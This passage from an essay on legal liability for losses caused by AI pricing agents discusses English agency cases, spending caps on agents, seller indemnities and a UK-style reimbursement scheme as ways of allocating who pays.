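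An AI agent has no money and owes no legal duties, so the principal can recover nothing from it. Unless its developer or the firm that sold it pays, she bears the loss from careless readings as well as reasonable ones. The expected losses in the table stay the same, because they were always hers, but the threat of having to pay no longer makes the agent careful.

Developers should therefore be stricter with AI agents than the law is with human ones. They could simply cap how much an agent may risk without an answer. Under a $500 cap, the agent could provisionally charge $80 an item for the whole batch, because she could lose at most $300. It could charge $60 an item for only 25 items, because charging that for the whole batch could lose her $2,000. The cap has to cover all the guesses the agent makes without an answer, taken together, because software can make the same mistake in 50 shops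 within a minute.

A seller of pricing agents could also promise to cover losses when the agent ignored evidence in files it had opened, or failed to ask when it could have. The seller can spread those losses across many customers and improve the software, while a single shopkeeper can do neither. The shopkeeper could still bear losses from a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction, as she would under *Ireland v Livingston*. Otherwise she would have little reason to write clearly or answer the agent's questions.

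Sellers may prefer contracts that leave every loss with the customer. The bank in *Swotbooks* had its customer sign a form directing the bank to make such payments "as the Bank thinks fit", but it stopped relying on that clause shortly before the trial. English law protects consumers from unfair terms, but a shopkeeper who buys software for her business may not count as a consumer.

Legislators can also decide who pays. After years of complaints about frauds like the one in *Philipp*, Parliament passed a law in 2023 that provides for banks to reimburse some victims. Under the proposed scheme, the sending and receiving banks would normally each pay half. It would cover very small businesses as well as consumers, but not international payments like Mrs Philipp's. The UK Supreme Court regarded reimbursement as a choice for Parliament and regulators, since it moves losses to banks that have broken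 no duty to their customers. A similar scheme for AI agents would give their makers a financial reason to make the agents more cautious.
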